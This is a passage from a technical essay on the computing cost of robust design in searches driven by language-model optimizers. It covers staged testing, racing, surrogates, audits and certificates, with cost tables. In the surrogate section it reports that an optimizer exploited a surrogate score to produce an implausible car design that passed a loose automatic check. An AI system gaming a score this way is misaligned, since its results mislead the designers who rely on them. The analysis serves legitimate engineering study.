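Some published comparisons do not establish how much performance users give up for robustness. When Zhou and colleagues penalized designs for weaknesses during the search, most of the improvement in transaction scheduling disappeared. The scores come from the original test workloads, so they do not show how much of the lost improvement users would have seen in practice.

The performance lost by choosing a robust design also depends on what that design replaces. The GPU policies optimized for paired CVaR still gained twice as much as the robust human-designed policy. For virtual machines, Karimi and colleagues' best heuristic reduced the average number of machines by 9.0%, compared with 0.1% for the human-designed alternative.

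A robust design may be worth choosing even if its average performance is worse. If the frequencies are right and the score includes everything that matters, M is the better choice, because the average already accounts for rare failures. R is better only if bad scenarios become more common or do harm that the score leaves out. Suppose every request that takes over 20 milliseconds misses a deadline, and each missed deadline is as bad as E extra milliseconds. M misses the deadline in 2% of use and R never does, so R is better when 0.02 × E > 2.08, or E > 104. A missed deadline would rarely be that harmful for a web page but could easily be for a machine controller.

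### The computation account

The testing time for a robust search is roughly

τ · (T·N + K·A + K·P + F·H).

- τ is the time for one run of a design in one scenario.
- T is the number of proposed designs, and N is the average number of scenarios in the test.
- K is the number of searches for bad scenarios, and A is the number of runs in each.
- P is the number of surviving designs that need a new score after each search.
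- F is the number of finalists, and H is the number of fresh scenarios for each.

Suppose an optimizer proposes 1,000 designs and starts with five nominal scenarios. After every 25 proposals, an inner loop uses 32 runs to find a bad scenario and adds it to the test. The ten surviving designs then run in the new scenario. With these additions, the average design runs in 24.5 scenarios. At the end, ten finalists run in 265 fresh scenarios each. If the selected finalist passes them all, that is enough to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 2%.

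The table compares a program test that takes one second with a fluid simulation that takes ten hours, both on one machine.

| Item | Runs | One-second test | Ten-hour simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 designs in 5 nominal scenarios | 5,000 | 1.4 hours | 5.7 years |
| The same designs in the added scenarios | 19,500 | 5.4 hours | 22.3 years |
| 40 searches for bad scenarios | 1,280 | 21 minutes | 1.5 years |
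| New scores for the survivors | 400 | 7 minutes | 0.5 years |
| Final check | 2,650 | 44 minutes | 3.0 years |
| Total | 28,830 | 8.0 hours | 32.9 years |

Making the design robust means this search needs almost six times as many runs. About two thirds of the runs test later designs in the bad scenarios already found, and only 4% go to searching for those scenarios. The whole plan finishes overnight if each run takes one second, but it would keep 100 machines busy for four months if each run took ten hours.

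### What published runs cost

Liu and colleagues, who developed RAISE, estimated how much computation several methods would need for a bin-packing search with 1,000 proposals. One of the methods, EoH-S, evolves a set of heuristics with different strengths and scores them on 128 varied scenarios. The table adds the processor time each method would need if every run took one second.

| Method | Runs | At one second each | Model cost |
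|---|---|---|---|
| EoH | 5,000 | 1.4 hours | $1.78 |
| RAISE | 17,880 | 5.0 hours | $1.79 |
| EoH-S | 128,000 | 35.6 hours | $1.81 |

RAISE and EoH-S have almost equal language-model costs because neither RAISE's inner search nor EoH-S's extra scenarios require more calls to the model. EoH-S's heuristics wasted almost as little space as RAISE's, but EoH-S needs seven times as many runs and someone to supply varied scenarios. It's a reasonable alternative to an adversarial search if runs take little computation and varied scenarios are available.

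The estimate for RAISE is probably too low. It includes 40 adversarial searches but assumes an average of 15 scenarios per test, which would be right for only about 20 searches. If every search added a scenario, the total would be about 27,000 runs. Liu and colleagues measured a running time of about two hours with 20 parallel workers.

The model costs more to run on larger programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that one proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, including retries. The RAISE estimate was about 2,800. The prompts are longer because they contain the current program and some earlier ones. At RAISE's average price per token, 1,000 such proposals would cost roughly $10 to $25.

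Differences in token use also distort comparisons between optimizers. On one task, two search methods with the same number of proposals differed by a factor of 1.9 in tokens. Writing a program from scratch took only 4,000 to 6,000 tokens. When Oved and colleagues gave independent sampling the same token budget as evolutionary search, evolutionary search was at most 5% better in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. It was 23% to 28% better in the other three, all on the same geometry problem. On tasks where the gap was small, a designer could probably move some of the model budget to testing without losing much performance.

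Auditing finished programs takes little processor time or money. Zhou and colleagues' tool used 2.4 hours of processor time and $8.95 in model fees to audit Prism, the GPU placement task. Three testing methods that don't use a language model took 5.8 to 6.7 hours each and found fewer weaknesses. A single general-purpose agent used 1.2 hours and $10.24.

The same tool needs much more computation when it provides feedback during a search, because it runs 100 search iterations for every candidate. If each iteration runs both the candidate and the original program, 1,000 candidates require up to 200,000 runs, 40 times as many as the nominal search in the example above. That many runs would take 56 hours with one-second tests and 228 years with ten-hour simulations.

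For TAILOR, Karimi and colleagues set a budget of $30 per search and used about 28,000 fresh workloads for each statistical certificate. Both the new heuristic and the baseline have to run on each workload, so a certificate takes about 56,000 runs, or about 16 hours at one second per run. The sample is this large because a statistical margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence requires at least 23,026 workloads, and halving the margin would quadruple that number.

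A program that falls back on the baseline whenever the baseline is better can be certified with a smaller sample. With about 3,700 workloads, the margin is 2.5 points, and the program can still be certified if it ties with the baseline on fewer than 2.5% of them. For the Azure virtual machines, Karimi and colleagues avoided the margin by running every workload in a finite collection.

Comparing with a baseline also avoids the computation needed to find the optimum. In one packing task, an exhaustive calculation for five-item sequences took 1.8 minutes on 16 processor cores. Karimi and colleagues project that the calculation for ten-item sequences would take 100,000 years.

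### Testing in stages

The simplest way to save computation is to stop testing weak designs early. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite reinforcement-learning algorithms, which train software agents by trial and error. A full test of one algorithm trains three agents for a million steps each and takes about 5.8 GPU-hours, so most candidates received only a short test.

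| Stage | Training | Candidates | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One agent, 50,000 steps | 230 | 37 |
| 2 | Two agents, 200,000 steps each | About 18 | 21 |
| 3 | Three agents, 1 million steps each | 5 | 29 |

Staged testing took about 87 GPU-hours in total. Fully testing all 230 candidates would have taken about 1,330, so staging reduced GPU time by a factor of about 15.

A designer with 87 GPU-hours would not fully test 230 candidates, though, so it is fairer to compare the staged method with fully testing as many candidates as that time allows. For one family of algorithms, that was 13 candidates, and the staged method scored 10.7% higher on average over four tasks. For another family, full testing did better on both tasks. The full-testing version also left out other parts of the search method, so staging may not explain the whole difference in either case.

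Short tests can eliminate good designs. The rank correlation with final scores was 0.73 for the first stage and 0.80 for the second, but Li and colleagues caution that much of the first-stage correlation reflects differences between tasks, not between candidates on the same task. The first stage also favours algorithms that learn quickly at the start. Chance also affects scores. On a task where a robot arm picks up and places an object, one evolved algorithm scored 2.9, 2,887 and 3.9 in three training runs.

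For robust design, shortening each run is safer than leaving out difficult scenarios. In the running example, if the first stage uses scenarios 1 and 4 with equal weights, the averages are 45 for S, 21 for M and 16 for R, so S is at risk of elimination. If the first stage used scenario 1 alone, M and R would be at risk instead.

### Racing and shared scenarios

Racing tests candidates in stages and drops weak ones along the way. irace, an open-source package for tuning algorithms, runs all candidates in a few scenarios, uses a statistical test to eliminate those that are clearly worse, and runs the rest in more scenarios. It then generates new candidates similar to the survivors and starts another race. Liu and colleagues note that such tools can only adjust the settings of a fixed algorithm, not write new logic, but the elimination rule works for any list of programs.

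A race can eliminate a robust design before a rare scenario is tested. If the race begins with five random scenarios, there is a 17% chance that all five are scenario 1. In that case, S beats M by two milliseconds every time, and a statistical test may eliminate M. Running known difficult scenarios first reduces this risk.

With a worst-case objective and no measurement noise, racing cannot eliminate the best design. Suppose design R has run in all four scenarios and its highest cost is 17. Designs S and M then start with scenario 4, where their costs are 80 and 30. Both costs exceed 17, so S and M are eliminated after one run each. The comparison takes six runs instead of twelve and gives the same answer.

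Testing competing designs in the same random scenarios also reduces the number of tests. The tester needs about 190 shared scenarios for M's average advantage over S to equal two standard errors, compared with 380 scenarios per design if each has its own. Comparing candidates with a baseline adds little computation if the scenarios stay fixed, because the baseline runs once in each scenario and the tester can reuse those results for every candidate.

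### Surrogates

For physical designs, surrogates save the most computation. The car surrogate in ShapeBench takes 72 seconds of processor time, while a full simulation takes 90 hours, 4,500 times as long.

Training a surrogate also takes computation. Fazliani and colleagues trained one for an uncrewed combat aircraft on 3,570 simulations. At about 1.13 GPU-hours each, these would take roughly 4,000 GPU-hours before the search begins. The 28,830 runs in the example would take about 33,000 GPU-hours with full simulations and ten hours of processor time with the surrogate. A surrogate is therefore worthwhile for a search of this size, provided its training data cover the scenarios as well as the shapes. For a single search with a few hundred runs, training one would take more computation than it saves.

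When the surrogate is very fast, the optimizer takes most of the time. ShapeBench's airfoil surrogate needs 1.2 milliseconds per evaluation, but OpenEvolve used 8.2 hours of processor time per 1,000 evaluations. Testing 1,000 airfoils at 100 flight conditions each would take only two minutes of surrogate time, so there is little reason to test fewer conditions.

An optimizer can exploit a surrogate as it can any other score. One of the implausible cars had a predicted drag coefficient of 0.065, while most real cars are above 0.2. The optimizer had pushed 16 of the 20 shape parameters close to their limits, where a surrogate is likely to be least reliable. An automatic check accepted the prediction because it allowed any drag coefficient between 0 and 1.5.

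Searching for bad scenarios can cause the opposite error, because it favours conditions in which the surrogate predicts worse performance than the design would really have. The optimizer may then give up performance to protect against a problem that does not exist. Surrogate errors can also be larger than the differences between designs. The airfoil surrogate's error in lift-to-drag ratio reached 18% for some designs, so it could not reliably rank designs whose ratios differ by 2% or 3%. The final candidate designs therefore need full simulations, including in the worst conditions that the search found.

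### Using audits sparingly

A tester can also reserve the checks that take the most computation for designs that might win. Oved and colleagues repeated a run only when a program's score would beat the best valid score so far, which took about six repeats per search of 200 proposals. If Zhou and colleagues' tool audited only such candidates, a search of 200 proposals might need 600 iterations instead of 20,000. The number would be higher if many candidates failed the audit, because the score to beat would then stay low. Auditing fewer candidates would also give the language model less feedback about weaknesses.

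Testing the next program on stored failures first takes little computation. Replaying 50 failures takes at most 100 runs, and a program that fails one does not need a longer audit. But a collection that never changes becomes another fixed test, so the tester should keep some failures out of the search and use them only at the end.

### Choosing a method

The table compares the main methods. The performance figures come from particular studies and could be very different for another task.

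| Method | Information needed | Performance given up | Computation | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise array | Noise factors and their levels | Depends on the weight given to variation | Often 4 to 8 runs per design | None outside the tested conditions | Misses a bad combination |
| Random scenarios and a held-out check | Distribution of use | None on average with enough scenarios | 150 fresh runs to show that one design fails at most 2% of the time | Limit on the failure rate | Conditions change |
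| Worst case, by formula | Uncertainty set and linear constraints | Under 1% to about 10% in linear programs | One larger optimization problem | Constraints hold throughout the set | Set is too small or too large |
| Search for failing scenarios | Valid ranges for scenarios | From nothing to the entire gain | Tens to hundreds of runs per search | None | Misses failures or finds unrealistic ones |
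| Paired CVaR with a certificate | Baseline, distribution of use and largest possible regression | 17.5 points for GPU requests, none for virtual machines | About 56,000 runs for the certificate | Better average and smaller tail gap | Conditions change, or no design qualifies |
| Distributionally robust objective | Distribution of use and radius | Grows with the radius | Almost none for reweighting, a search for new scenarios | Limit on average cost within the ambiguity set | Wrong radius or missing scenarios |

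If a test takes about a second, random scenarios and a paired tail average are a good default. The designer can test promising candidates on hundreds of scenarios, run an adversarial audit of the finalists and do a final check on fresh data. If regressions do little harm, optimizing the average over the same scenarios will usually benefit users more. A certificate is most useful when a trusted baseline exists and replacing it with a worse design would do serious harm.

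If a test takes hours, the designer has to use knowledge of the physics to choose which scenarios to run. A sensible plan is to search many conditions with a surrogate, then run full simulations of a few finalists at the extremes, at points between the tested conditions, and wherever the surrogate predicts the worst results. A noise array can replace the surrogate if the design has only a few adjustable parameters. After 20 successful simulations in random conditions, the designer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is at most 15%. Lowering that limit to 2% takes 150 successful simulations, or 1,500 hours of computing at 10 hours each, which is practical for one finished design but not for every proposal.

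For safety-critical uses, it is better to start by optimizing for the worst case over a physically justified set of conditions, with hard limits on anything that must not fail. Random testing alone is rarely enough. Showing that a design fails at most once in a million uses requires about three million runs without a failure, which would take 35 days at one second each and 3,400 years at ten hours each. Designers should therefore prove whatever they can, search for failures in what they can't prove, and have the system switch to a simpler, well-understood design when conditions leave the range they have checked.
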